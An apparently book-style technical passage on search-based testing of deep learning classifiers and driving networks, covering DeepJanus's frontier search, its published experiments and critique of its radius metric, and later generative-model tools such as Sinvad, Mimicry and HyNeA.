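DeepJanus now has to choose two of the four pairs. Child 1 is better than Parent 1 on both functions and therefore dominates it. Child 1, Child 2 and Parent 2 don't dominate one another, so they share the first front. DeepJanus keeps Child 1 and Parent 2, which have infinite crowding distance because they are at the ends of the front, and drops Child 2, which is in the middle. The new population has one pair on the frontier and one that is still well inside the region of correct behaviour but far from anything in the archive.

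In the next generation, Child 1 is in the archive, so by the published formula its sparseness is zero and its $f_1$ falls from 5.86 to −0.24. Parent 2's $f_1$ stays at 6.90 if Y is still the nearest archived pair. Finding a frontier pair lowers the $f_1$ of similar pairs, which shifts the search towards unexplored regions. Child 1 can still survive and breed because its $f_2$ is −1.

Suppose later mutations move the passing member of Child 1 towards the border, until its score is 0.04 and the members are 1.2 apart. If the new pair is within 4 of Child 1, and no other archived pair is nearer, it replaces Child 1. Both pairs have an $f_2$ of −1, so only the archive's rules determine which one is kept. Mutation changes one member at a time, so a pair often has to straddle the frontier with its members far apart before they can move closer together.

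### Published settings and their cost

Riccio and Tonella chose their settings after a few preliminary runs:

| Setting | Digits | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the population | 100 | 12 |
| Generations | 4,000 | 100 |
| Size of a mutation | 0.01 to 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Archive threshold $t_a$ | 4 | 35 |
| Weight $k$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The thresholds of 4 and 35 can't be compared because they are in different units. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the digit threshold suggests, a distance of 4 corresponds to flipping 16 pixels from black to white. Moving the white stroke sideways by one pixel gave a larger distance, 6.3, so even modest changes in shape can count as a new part of the frontier.

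The low values of $k$ make $f_1$ strongly favour novelty. On digits, moving a pair's members 10 units further apart lowers $f_1$ only as much as moving the pair 1 unit further from the archive raises it. On roads, the ratio is 100 to 1. Riccio and Tonella give $k = 1$ as a safe default and suggest lowering it when trial runs end with few pairs in the archive. A lower weight helps the search spread out, but it also relies more on the archive to favour pairs whose members are close together.

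The population size and number of generations determine how long a search takes. The digit search breeds $100 \times 4{,}000 = 400{,}000$ pairs and the driving search $12 \times 100 = 1{,}200$. Mutation changes only one member, so each new pair requires at least one new run of the system, and repopulation adds more. *DeepHyperion* (2021), which presents a test generator with the same input models, reports that a digit test takes milliseconds and a driving simulation several minutes. At 2 milliseconds each, 400,000 classifications take about 13 minutes, not counting the time to redraw images and measure distances. At 3 minutes each, 1,200 simulations take 60 hours, even though the driving search breeds only about one pair for every 333 in the digit search.

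For its comparison, *DeepHyperion* gave DeepJanus one hour per run on digits and ten hours on driving. DeepJanus returned an average of about 43 misbehaviours on digits and 5 on driving. Five roads are a sparse sample of a frontier, though the counts are low partly because the archive rejects or replaces pairs that resemble earlier ones.

The hardware requirements are ordinary. The documentation of the driving version, *DeepJanus-BNG*, describes a single Windows computer with 32 GB of memory and a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The tool also ran with a much weaker GeForce 940MX.

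### Adapting the search to another task

DeepJanus's selection, its archive rule and the form of both fitness functions carry over to a new task unchanged. The tester must supply an input model, a way to turn it into real inputs, and seeds, constraints, mutations, a distance and a score suited to the task. The threshold, the weight and the mutation range also need new values. Riccio and Tonella distribute separate versions of the tool for digits, driving and eye gaze.

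The input model is usually the hardest part of this approach, and Riccio and Tonella consider the need for a good one its main limitation. Safety engineers in the car and aircraft industries often have such models already. For handwriting, Potrace could derive one from each image. For eye gaze, an existing program supplied only part of the model. In DeepMetis, Riccio and colleagues used UnityEyes, which draws an eye from settings for the head, pupil, iris, skin and lighting. Users can request particular head and eye angles, but the program sets everything else. To learn which values of those other settings were valid, the researchers generated more than a million images and recorded the range of each setting.

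Unlike DeepJanus, DeepMetis searches for inputs that a network handles correctly but deliberately damaged copies of it get wrong, to make a test set better at detecting such damage. It replaces DeepJanus's fitness functions but keeps the archive, the reward for novelty and repopulation.

A more distant descendant of DeepJanus tests applications built on large language models. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each request to an in-car assistant by features such as venue type, cuisine, minimum rating and politeness of wording. A language model turns the features into a sentence, and another rates the assistant's reply. The distance between two requests is calculated from their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

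Sorokin and colleagues kept NSGA-II and the archive threshold, but their archive holds single failures instead of pairs. The search leaves out any new failure too close to an archived one, because there is no distance between pair members to compare. They also changed repopulation, since their search has no fixed set of seeds to return to. One variant inserts random requests, and another draws a batch of random requests for each free place and inserts the one furthest from the archive.

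### Where the search can stall

In preliminary experiments without the sparseness term, Riccio and Tonella found that the search tended to get stuck in local optima and covered only a tiny part of the frontier. Riccio and colleagues report that repopulation and the reward for novelty produced more diverse solutions than standard NSGA-II. These early trials guided the design but don't separate the contribution of each addition.

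Neither addition helps much when small changes to a digit don't change its score. If a classifier's confidence on a seed is so high that the computer rounds the probability of "5" to 1 and the others to 0, moving a control point slightly leaves eval at exactly 1. The search then has nothing to guide it towards the frontier, and it depends on chance or the reward for novelty to reach a digit that the classifier labels with less confidence.

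The score for roads also has flat stretches because it depends only on the car's worst moment. If the car comes closest to leaving its lane at the third bend, making the eighth slightly sharper doesn't change the score until the eighth becomes the worst. Many mutations therefore require a simulation of several minutes but don't show whether the search is nearing the frontier. The search has only 12 pairs and 100 generations, so it can't waste many simulations this way.

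Noise in the simulator can also produce false frontier pairs, because the published algorithm doesn't repeat simulations before adding a pair to the archive. Suppose that the car passes on one road and, by chance, fails on a nearly identical one. The pair enters the archive if it is far from the pairs already there. If it is close to a genuine frontier pair, its two roads are probably more similar to each other than those in the genuine pair, since a chance failure doesn't depend on a real difference between the roads. The archive would then replace the genuine pair with the false one.

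## What DeepJanus found on digits and lane keeping

Riccio and Tonella (2020) presented DeepJanus and the first experiments on the frontier of behaviours at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. They trained a good and a poor version of each system and compared the two frontiers. They expected the good version to fail mainly outside the validity domain, for example on a 5 that nobody can read, and the poor version to fail on many inputs it should have handled.

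### Good and poor models

Both digit classifiers used the same design from the Keras software library and trained on the same 60,000 MNIST images. They differed only in the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the network. The classifier trained with a rate of 1 reached 99.11% accuracy on the test set, and the one trained with a rate of 0.001 reached 84.34%.

Both driving networks used the DAVE-2 design and learned to imitate the simulator's autopilot at up to 15 mph. The good network's training data included 30 varied roads. The poor network's included only one, a regular wave with the centre line $y = 10\sin(x/10)$ in metres. At each crest, this road has a curve radius of 10 m (about 33 feet), tighter than the 47-foot minimum in the American guidelines.

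Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus ten times on each of the four models. Each digit run started from 100 correctly classified 5s, and each driving run from 12 roads on which the car kept its lane.

To judge the validity of the digit images, the researchers ran DeepJanus once more for every digit class on each classifier. They sampled nine misclassified images per class, or 90 per classifier, spread evenly from the least to the most distorted. Twenty workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk each labelled nine images, plus an easy tenth one to check their attention, and rated their confidence from −2 to 2. An image counted as valid if the worker named the digit class of its seed. A road counted as valid if its tightest bend met the 47-foot guideline, so roads needed no human judges.

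### How much of the frontier was valid

| Model | Failing frontier inputs | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good digit classifier | 90 | 69 | 76.7% |
| Poor digit classifier | 90 | 82 | 91.1% |
| Good driving network | 142 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Poor driving network | 229 | 56 | 24.5% |

The driving result is clearer than the digit result. The good network failed on only one valid road, whose tightest bend had a radius 0.37 feet (about 11 cm) above the minimum allowed. Since DeepJanus doesn't repeat its simulations, even that failure could be a fluke. The poor network failed on 56 valid roads, but these were also close to the limit, with an average minimum radius of 49.3 feet and a standard deviation of 2 feet. They are real failures on permitted roads, but the count depends heavily on the limit highway engineers chose, and most of the 56 roads would be invalid if it were 10% stricter.

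On digits, the good classifier fails Riccio and Tonella's quality check because more than three quarters of its sampled failing inputs were valid. This is expected because a classifier with 99.11% accuracy misreads about 89 of the 10,000 test images, nearly all of which are ordinary, legible digits, so valid failures existed before DeepJanus generated anything. Hardly any real classifier could pass the check if the search were thorough. A tester can still use the size of the overlap to compare two models, as the experiment does.

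Riccio and Tonella defend the good classifier by describing the valid inputs on its frontier as "challenging to handle even for humans". The confidence ratings give this some support. Workers who named the expected digit had an average confidence of 0.46 on the good classifier's images, about midway between "borderline" and "quite confident", compared with 1.52 on the poor classifier's. But these workers had read the images correctly, and their ratings varied so much (a standard deviation of 1.26) that many of the images can't have been very hard.

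The difference between 69 and 82 is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.014. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two classifiers had the same underlying share of valid images. However, only one person judged each image. If three of the 82 answers that matched the seed had not matched it, the p-value would have been about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

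### Readable, or still a 5?

The rule for digits combines validity with label preservation. A failing image was invalid if the worker couldn't read it or saw a clear digit of another class. The second kind of image would be valid under Riccio and Tonella's 2022 definition.

The merged rule is more useful for counting the classifier's mistakes because it leaves out images whose correct answer has changed, but it causes problems for the quality check. The 21 "invalid" images from the good classifier could be scribbles, clear digits that the classifier labelled correctly, or 5s that one worker misread, and the published counts don't separate these cases. Under the 2022 definition, the overlap with the validity domain would be at least as large.

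Weißl and colleagues later had new raters assess the two properties separately. They ran DeepJanus on different classifiers and three sets of images, with about 20 raters and ten DeepJanus images per set:

| Images | Raters recognised some class | Raters recognised the original class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 83.0% | 69.0% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 81.6% | 26.6% |
| SVHN house numbers | 79.0% | 32.8% |

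These figures aren't an exact replication, because the images could come from either side of the boundary. The digit results are still close to those of 2020, and the gap of 14 percentage points means that a noticeable share of the images had become other digits. The gap for clothing is 55 points. A small change in outline may make a T-shirt look like a dress, so a tester who counted every recognisable garment as a valid failure would blame the classifier for many labels that people agree with.

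### Which frontier looks harder

Riccio and Tonella also showed people one input from each model's frontier, side by side, and asked which digit was easier to read or which road was easier to drive. Two workers judged each pair, and 40 took part in all.

| System | Both found the poor model's input easier | Both found the good model's input easier | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77 | 4 | 19 |
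| Roads | 79 | 9 | 12 |

Where the workers agreed, they found the poor model's input easier in 95% of cases for digits and 89% for roads. The totals come to 100 pairs per system, but ten surveys with nine comparisons each yield only 90. The extra ten may be the attention checks, which had obvious answers. Even if all ten were counted as cases where the poor model's input was easier, removing them would lower the shares only to about 94% and 88%.

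This is probably the most convincing result in the study, because it doesn't depend on a validity cut-off or a distance formula. It also matches how a developer would use the tool, looking through the pairs and judging whether the system should have coped. But the models differed greatly in quality, and test accuracy alone would have been enough to tell the digit classifiers apart. The experiment didn't include models that score alike on the test set but fail differently elsewhere, which would be harder and more useful to distinguish.

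### The frontier radius

To compare frontiers with a number, Riccio and Tonella defined the radius as the average distance of the frontier inputs $S$ from a reference input $\Omega$ that the system should handle easily:

$$\mathrm{radius}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m \in S} \mathrm{dist}(m, \Omega)$$

For digits, $\Omega$ is the same digit in Freestyle Script, a computer font that resembles handwriting. For roads, $\Omega$ is a straight road. The inner radius uses the passing members of the pairs, and the outer radius uses the failing ones. A larger radius is supposed to mean that the system tolerates larger changes before it misbehaves.

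Riccio and Tonella also ran DLFuzz from the same seeds and measured its outer radius. DLFuzz follows the network's gradients to find pixel changes that cause errors while keeping the image close to the seed. All the digit results below are for the digit 5, but Riccio and Tonella report similar results for the other digits.

| Frontier | Good model | Poor model | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
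| DeepJanus, digits, inner | 10.575 | 10.284 | 0.0003 | 1.99 |
| DeepJanus, digits, outer | 10.597 | 10.328 | 0.0006 | 1.87 |
| DeepJanus, roads, inner | 55.968 | 52.853 | 0.018 | 1.64 |
| DeepJanus, roads, outer | 57.236 | 55.565 | 0.093 | 0.79 |
| DLFuzz, digits, outer | 9.889 | 9.976 | 0.385 | −0.40 |

The good model has the larger radius in all four DeepJanus rows. The study's text describes the difference on roads as significant, but only the difference in inner radius meets the study's threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the outer radius is 0.093.

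The outer gaps are small, at 2.6% for digits and 3.0% for roads. The effect size for digits is still "large" because it divides the gap by the typical spread between runs. The standard deviations of 0.188 and 0.078 pool to about 0.144, so the effect size is $(10.597 - 10.328)/0.144 \approx 1.87$. This means that repeated runs give nearly the same radius, so ten runs are enough to detect a small difference. It doesn't mean that the good classifier tolerates much more distortion.

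However, 2.6% may understate the difference, because a handwritten 5 is already far from a printed one before anybody alters it. DLFuzz's images barely differ from the seeds and lie about 9.9 from the reference, so most of the radius of 10.6 probably reflects the difference between handwriting and the font. If the seeds start at roughly 9.9, DeepJanus ended up about 0.7 further out on the good classifier, twice the 0.35 on the poor one. This estimate is shaky because DLFuzz's noise also adds some distance. Riccio and Tonella don't report the radius of the unaltered seeds, which would have made the other figures much easier to interpret.

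### What an average distance leaves out

Suppose we could plot inputs on a plane with $\Omega$ at the centre. One search returns four frontier inputs at a distance of 10, to the north, south, east and west. Another returns four nearly identical frontier inputs, all to the east at a distance of 10.5. The second search has the larger radius even though it explored only one spot on the frontier.

DeepJanus had a significantly larger radius than DLFuzz on both classifiers, and Riccio and Tonella infer that it explores the frontier more thoroughly. The radius can't support that inference, because DLFuzz looks for small changes, so its images stay nearer to the seeds. For a search that aims to find the nearest failure, a small radius is a good result. DeepJanus's novelty reward is a reason to expect wider exploration, but confirming it would require measuring how much the failures differ from one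 another.

The study's other finding about DLFuzz is more convincing. DLFuzz's radius didn't distinguish the good classifier from the poor one, and the small difference was in the wrong direction, as one would expect if a few well-chosen pixel changes can make either network misclassify a digit. Riccio and Tonella also consider DeepJanus's digits more realistic. Their sample images support this, since DeepJanus's strokes are smooth and DLFuzz's are blurred and speckled, but they didn't ask the crowdworkers to rate DLFuzz's images.

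DeepJanus was not compared with DLFuzz on driving, because DLFuzz alters one stored image at a time and checks the network's output for it. A car leaves its lane after a long sequence of images, each depending on how the network steered a moment earlier. DLFuzz would have to alter the camera images while the simulation was running, which it cannot do.

The study uses the radius to judge the size of the region inside the frontier, but the radius doesn't measure volume either. If that region were a ball, a radius 2.6% larger would mean 2.8 times the volume in a space of 40 control-point coordinates and more than 500 million times the volume in the 784-dimensional space of pixels. Real frontiers aren't balls, so neither figure describes the classifiers, but they show that a ratio of radii is a poor guide to relative volume.

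Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, measured the volume of the region of environment settings to which an agent adapts. The agents they tested learn by trial and error and can keep learning when their surroundings change. Their tool, AlphaTest, varies a few parameters of the environment and looks for two similar settings, one to which the agent adapts and one to which it doesn't. It then fills in the untested settings by interpolation and computes the volume. This is feasible with a handful of parameters, but no search could sample a space of 784 pixels, or even 40 coordinates, densely enough to interpolate.

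Riccio and Tonella anticipated two objections to the radius. They call the choice of $\Omega$ conventional and report that they reached the same conclusions with other reference inputs in both domains, though they don't print those results. They also say they chose existing distance measures and didn't tune them to their experiments. These replies make it less likely that the good models' larger radii are an accident of the font or the straight road. They don't address the gap between average distance and thoroughness, which remains whichever reference the tester picks.

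### Later tests of the same tool

*DeepHyperion* (2021) reran DeepJanus and used other measures. DLFuzz found 111 misbehaviours in an hour on digits, more than twice as many as DeepJanus, though DeepJanus's archive discards near-copies. The paper also measured how widely the failures spread over several grids of digit features. On the grid for boldness and broken strokes, the failures from the paper's new tool spread much more widely than DeepJanus's but only slightly more widely than DLFuzz's. This suggests that DLFuzz's failures were more varied than DeepJanus's on those features, contrary to what the radius had seemed to show.

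In their DeepMetis experiments, Riccio and colleagues used frontier digits to improve a weak test set. Its 4,813 digits could seldom tell a sound classifier from 12 deliberately damaged ones, with an average detection score of 2%. They ran DeepJanus on the sound classifier and added the frontier digits that it read correctly. Adding only eight digits per run on average raised the score to 61%, which suggests that digits a sound classifier only just reads correctly are good at exposing a weaker one. DLFuzz raised the score to 85%, but it needed 91 images, each of which a person might have to label, and it searched on the damaged classifiers directly.

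The result didn't hold for gaze estimation, where 76 frontier inputs raised the average score only from 29% to 33% and improved detection for just two of the ten damaged networks.

Riccio and colleagues also tried running DeepJanus on the damaged networks and keeping the frontier inputs that made those networks fail. They dropped the idea after preliminary runs because the original network failed on almost all of those inputs too. This happened even with severe damage, such as removing about 90% of the digit classifier's training data.

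## Boundary search with generative image models

DeepJanus needs an input model, and nobody has one for photographs. Potrace, the tool that derives its digit models, would remove the colours, shading and most of the detail from a photograph of a dog. DeepJanus is already slow on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When Weißl and colleagues ran it on SVHN, 15,000 predictions took 105 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds on MNIST, and the times varied greatly. DeepJanus's mutations depend on certain patterns in the traced curves, and when an image lacks them, time is lost on mutations that have no effect.

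A generative model learns from examples how to turn a short list of numbers into a new image, so a tester can search over those numbers without having to describe what a dog looks like. But the tester gives up explicit rules. A road model can include a rule that rejects roads that cross themselves, whereas a generative model relies only on its training data and can produce images that nobody recognises.

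### Searching a latent space

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) describes Sinvad, an early tool of this kind. Sinvad is built on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder $E$ compresses an image into a latent vector (400 numbers for MNIST), and the decoder $D$ turns a latent vector back into an image.

The benefit shows when a tester wants something halfway between two images. Averaging the pixels of a 7 and a 9 gives a double exposure, with both digits visible at half brightness. Sinvad averages the latent vectors instead:

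$$x_t = D\big((1-t)\,E(x_0) + t\,E(x_1)\big)$$

At $t = 0.5$, the result is usually a single digit with an intermediate shape. Binary search, which needs such midpoints, can therefore be used on photographs.

To find boundary images, Sinvad starts from a seed $x_0$ and minimises this fitness function:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the classifier gives } x \text{ the same label as } x_0 \\ |E(x) - E(x_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

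The best candidate is the one closest to the seed in latent space that gets a different label from the seed. It must lie near the frontier. If it were well past the frontier, the straight line from the seed to the candidate would cross the frontier earlier, and a point just after that crossing would be closer to the seed and still get a different label.

Sinvad creates its first population by adding random noise to the seed's latent vector. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 400 coordinates, so the typical shift has a length of $\sqrt{400} = 20$, and the search starts far from the seed and moves towards it. The search uses crossover, small mutations, and resets of randomly chosen coordinates to the seed's values. Kang and colleagues found that these resets speed it up considerably. Unlike DeepJanus's second fitness function, Sinvad's gives the same infinite score to every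 digit that keeps its label, so it can't guide the search until some candidate changes label.

On MNIST, the gap between the two highest class probabilities averaged 0.06 for Sinvad's images and 0.996 for ordinary test images. On ImageNet-32, which contains photographs from 1,000 classes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the averages were 0.04 and 0.20. The classifier already gave its top two classes similar probabilities for most of those photographs, so the search could not narrow the gap as much.

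Kang and colleagues also ran a human study, using 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from a similar set of handwritten letters. They made boundary images from these seeds with Sinvad and with two adversarial attacks that alter pixels. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled the two classes on either side of the network's decision boundary. Among the boundary images and the unaltered seed, Sinvad's image was the most confusing for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters.

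Kang and colleagues count people's hesitation over Sinvad's images in the tool's favour, and it is reasonable evidence about the search space. A search through raw pixels can fool a network with noise while people still see the original digit. If people hesitate too, the shape of the digit must have changed. But their hesitation also makes the images poor evidence of faults, because an even split in the network's output is then reasonable.

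In the more useful experiment, Kang and colleagues swapped some training labels between classes that the network rarely confuses, such as 0 and 1, and measured how often Sinvad could turn an image of one class into one that the network put in the other. On MNIST, with up to 10% of labels swapped, the rise in this success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of swapped labels, compared with 0.53 for test-set errors. Above 20%, the two measures did about equally well. The images don't all have to be valid failures for this use, because a developer only needs to know which pair of classes to investigate.

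The generator also introduces errors. One classifier for ten ImageNet classes scored 67.4% on the original test photographs. It scored 59.5% on the same photographs after a very deep autoencoder had encoded and decoded them without any search, and 32.6% when a simpler autoencoder was used. Some of the errors that a tool like Sinvad reports may therefore come from blurred or distorted reconstructions.

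### Mixing two images layer by layer

Mimicry, the tool from Weißl and colleagues, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic. StyleGAN, the type of GAN Mimicry uses, first converts random numbers and a class label into an intermediate latent vector $w$, which has a separate part for each layer of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. If a tester mixes a blue car with a white truck, the choice of layers to mix determines whether the result is a white car or a blue vehicle shaped like a truck.

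The search goes as follows:

1. The tester picks a class, such as 5. Mimicry samples a latent vector $w_0$ for that class and generates an image. If the classifier doesn't label it 5, Mimicry discards it and samples another.
2. Mimicry takes the classifier's second most likely class, such as 6, as the target and samples a latent vector $w_g$ for that class.
3. It creates a population of random strategies. Each strategy $\kappa$ has one weight between 0 and 1 per layer, and mixes the two vectors:

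$$w' = \kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa) w_g$$

4. It generates an image from each mixture, runs the classifier and scores the result.
5. An evolutionary algorithm called AGE-MOEA-2 uses the scores to produce new strategies, and steps 3 to 5 repeat with these in place of the random ones.

If a layer has the value 2 in $w_0$ and −1 in $w_g$, a weight of 0.7 gives $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 1.1$. A weight of 1 keeps the original layer, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the layer from $w_g$.

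DeepJanus accepts a change to any wrong label, whereas Mimicry targets the class that the classifier rates second most likely. That class should have the nearest border, and Mimicry can switch targets if another border turns out to be closer. No person labels the images, because Mimicry treats the class it requested from the generator as the correct label. This makes step 1 a little wasteful, since an image generated as a 5 but classified as a 6 is either a genuine failure or a generator error, and Mimicry discards it without checking which.

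Mimicry scores each mixture on two objectives and minimises both. The first is the confidence balance. With one target class, it is the difference between the probabilities of the original class $a$ and the target class $b$, divided by their sum:

$$\omega_{dcb} = \frac{|p_a - p_b|}{p_a + p_b}$$

For the 5 with probabilities of 70.5% for "5" and 26% for "6", the balance is $0.445/0.965 \approx 0.46$. If a mixture brings these probabilities to 46% and 44%, the balance falls to $0.02/0.90 \approx 0.02$. The search approaches zero from either side, so the classifier may be narrowly right or narrowly wrong about the final image.

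Weißl and colleagues intend the denominator to reward images on which the two classes hold most of the probability, but it does so only when the two classes' probabilities differ. If the classifier gives "5" and "6" 10% each and "3" 80%, the balance is still zero, the best possible value. Switching the target to "3" would fix this, because the balance would then be $0.70/0.90 \approx 0.78$.

The second objective rewards novelty. It measures how far a new strategy $a$ is from the nearest strategy $p$ in the parent population, where $n$ is the number of weights:

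$$\omega_{d2} = 1 - \min_{a,p} \frac{\lVert a - p \rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a generator has four layers, a parent has weights (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5) and a new strategy has weights (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2). The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$. Dividing this by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 0.25, so the objective is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Mimicry compares these weights, unlike DeepJanus, which compares the inputs themselves. Two strategies with different weights can produce nearly the same image if the layers in which they differ have little visible effect.

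Mimicry blends layers gradually, instead of swapping them whole, for finer control. As a side effect, the novelty objective pushes the blending weights towards 0 and 1, so the result resembles layer swapping. Without this objective, the weights on CIFAR-10 spread out more evenly.

### Mimicry against DeepJanus and Sinvad

Weißl and colleagues compared the three tools on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used only ten ImageNet classes, at 128 by 128 pixels. The system under test was always a WideResNet-50-2 classifier. Each tool searched for ten boundary images per class and could use up to 15,000 predictions for each image, or 1.5 million per dataset. DeepJanus could run only on the first three datasets.

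The escape ratio is the share of final images for which the original class is no longer among the classifier's top two. A high ratio means the search often ended near a border between other classes.

| Images | Escape ratio, Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus | Seconds per 15,000 predictions, Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 79 | 3 | 4 |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 77 | 3 | 8 |
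| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 78 | 4 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – | 81 | 5 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – | 413 | 8 | – |

Mimicry stays on the intended border far better than the other methods once the images get complicated, but it is slow. At 413 seconds per image, a hundred ImageNet images take about 11.5 hours, not counting the time to train the generator.

Mimicry's images were also the closest to a 50–50 tie on all five sets, though its lead over Sinvad on MNIST could be chance (p = 0.28). This measure favours Mimicry, which minimises nearly the same quantity, whereas DeepJanus looks for pairs on either side of the border, not for ties. The comparison shows that Mimicry is good at finding uncertain inputs, but gives little evidence about which tool would find the better frontier pairs.

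Sinvad was also at a disadvantage because it shrinks its mutations when it stops making progress and eventually ends the search. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped as early as its settings allowed, so its poor results there may be due as much to this stopping rule as to the autoencoder.

The human ratings are more informative because no tool optimised for them. The raters who assessed DeepJanus's images also assessed ten images per set from each of the other two tools, and ticked every class they could see.

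| Images | Some class recognised, Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus | Original class recognised, Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 46.0% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 41.7% | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| SVHN | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% | 24.0% | 13.4% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 58.9% | – | 47.0% | 25.5% | – |
| ImageNet | 71.1% | 70.7% | – | 18.8% | 24.3% | – |

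Mimicry has the highest validity on every dataset, though only by a small margin on ImageNet. However, DeepJanus preserves the original label more often on MNIST and SVHN, and Mimicry's label preservation rate never exceeds 47%. On MNIST, 42.2% of the ratings named Mimicry's target class, almost as many as named the original, so people were about as divided as the classifier.

Weißl and colleagues treat either answer as a success, since a boundary image should show features of both classes. That makes sense for mapping where a classifier's prediction changes. But a tester who wants failures has to discard the images that really have become the other class, and on MNIST, DeepJanus's output would need less of this sorting.

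On ImageNet, raters saw the original class in 18.8% of cases, the target class in 6.4%, and some class in 71.1%. So in nearly half of all cases, they picked an animal that was neither the original nor the target. The choice of classes may partly explain this, since five of the ten were sharks and rays, and not everyone can tell a tiger shark from a great white even in a good photograph. Weißl and colleagues don't report ratings for unaltered images, which would show how much of the confusion was there from the start. They suggest that Sinvad does better here because it mostly blurs the seed, and an animal such as an ostrich is still recognisable when blurred at this resolution.

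### Keeping images recognisable

One way to get more recognisable images out of a GAN is truncation, which pulls each latent vector towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

With $\psi = 1$, the coordinates don't change. With $\psi = 0.6$, a coordinate of 2.5 whose average is 0.5 moves to $0.5 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.7$. Lower values of $\psi$ give more typical and less varied images.

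Merabishvili and colleagues tested this with Mimicry's generators. For each seed, they mixed the truncated latent vector with that of a rival class and used repeated halving to find the smallest amount of mixing that changed the label. They kept the result only if the distance between the images before and after was within a fixed limit, which DeepJanus lacks. Each setting ran until it had 25 such pairs. Two assessors then judged whether the misclassified image was still a valid example of its original class, which covers both label preservation and validity. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between the images the assessors accepted.

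| Images | $\psi$ | Accepted by assessors | Diversity | Seeds tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 11 of 25 | 0.194 | 504 |
| MNIST | 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 | 455 |
| FashionMNIST | 1.0 | 23 of 25 | 0.240 | 431 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.6 | 24 of 25 | 0.166 | 392 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 13 of 25 | 0.424 | 275 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 17 of 25 | 0.383 | 158 |

On MNIST, truncation nearly doubled the number of usable failures but reduced diversity by about a fifth. On FashionMNIST there was almost nothing to gain, and the four extra images on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. Stronger truncation, at 0.5, lowered the number of usable MNIST failures to 17.

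The study also reports a "fault rate", the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds. For MNIST it rises from $11/504 \approx 2.2\%$ to $20/455 \approx 4.4\%$. Every accepted image is a failure by construction, so the rate measures how many seeds a tester needs, not how often the classifier errs. On MNIST, an adaptive version that lowers $\psi$ for each seed only until the seed becomes usable reached $15/161 \approx 9.3\%$ and the highest diversity of any setting. It brought no such gain on CIFAR-10.

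Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation without mixing, lowering $\psi$ step by step until the label changed. They state in their abstract that mixing finds faults at a higher rate, but on FashionMNIST truncation alone produced 25 accepted failures from 93 seeds (27%), compared with 13% for the best mixing setting. In one MNIST pair produced by truncation alone, the passing image was the one outside the validity domain. At $\psi = 1$ the classifier gave the expected label to an image that people rejected, and at $\psi = 0.55$ the image became legible but the classifier got it wrong.

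Another remedy is a better generator. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, and they produce more convincing photographs than GANs do. The many steps make each image expensive, which is a problem for a search that needs thousands of them. HyNeA, which Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, introduced, needs far fewer. (Oliver Weissl, also spelled Weißl, led the work on Mimicry too.)

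HyNeA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a trainable copy of some of its parts, the HyperNet. The connections between them start at zero, so the first image comes out as it would have without the addition. HyNeA then runs the classifier on the image and computes a loss for the target class $t$:

$$L = \lVert x' - x \rVert - \log p_t$$

The first term is the pixel distance between the altered image $x'$ and the original $x$, and the second falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target. Raising $p_t$ from 2% to 50% lowers the second term from 3.9 to 0.7, so the change reduces the total loss if it adds less than 3.2 to the pixel distance. HyNeA backpropagates the loss through the classifier and every denoising step, adjusts the HyperNet slightly and generates the image again, repeating these steps until the label changes. It needs no examples of failures to learn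 from, but it needs access to the classifier's internals, whereas DeepJanus, Sinvad and Mimicry need only the classifier's outputs.

On ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers, HyNeA changed the label to the intended class every time. It needed between 17 and 25 predictions per image on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. The time difference was much smaller (94 seconds against 109 on one classifier), because backpropagating a loss through a diffusion model is slow. The third tool in the comparison, GIFTbench, adds noise to a diffusion model's latent vectors and recombines them. It also changed every label, but at least three quarters of its images ended up in a class that had not been among the top two.

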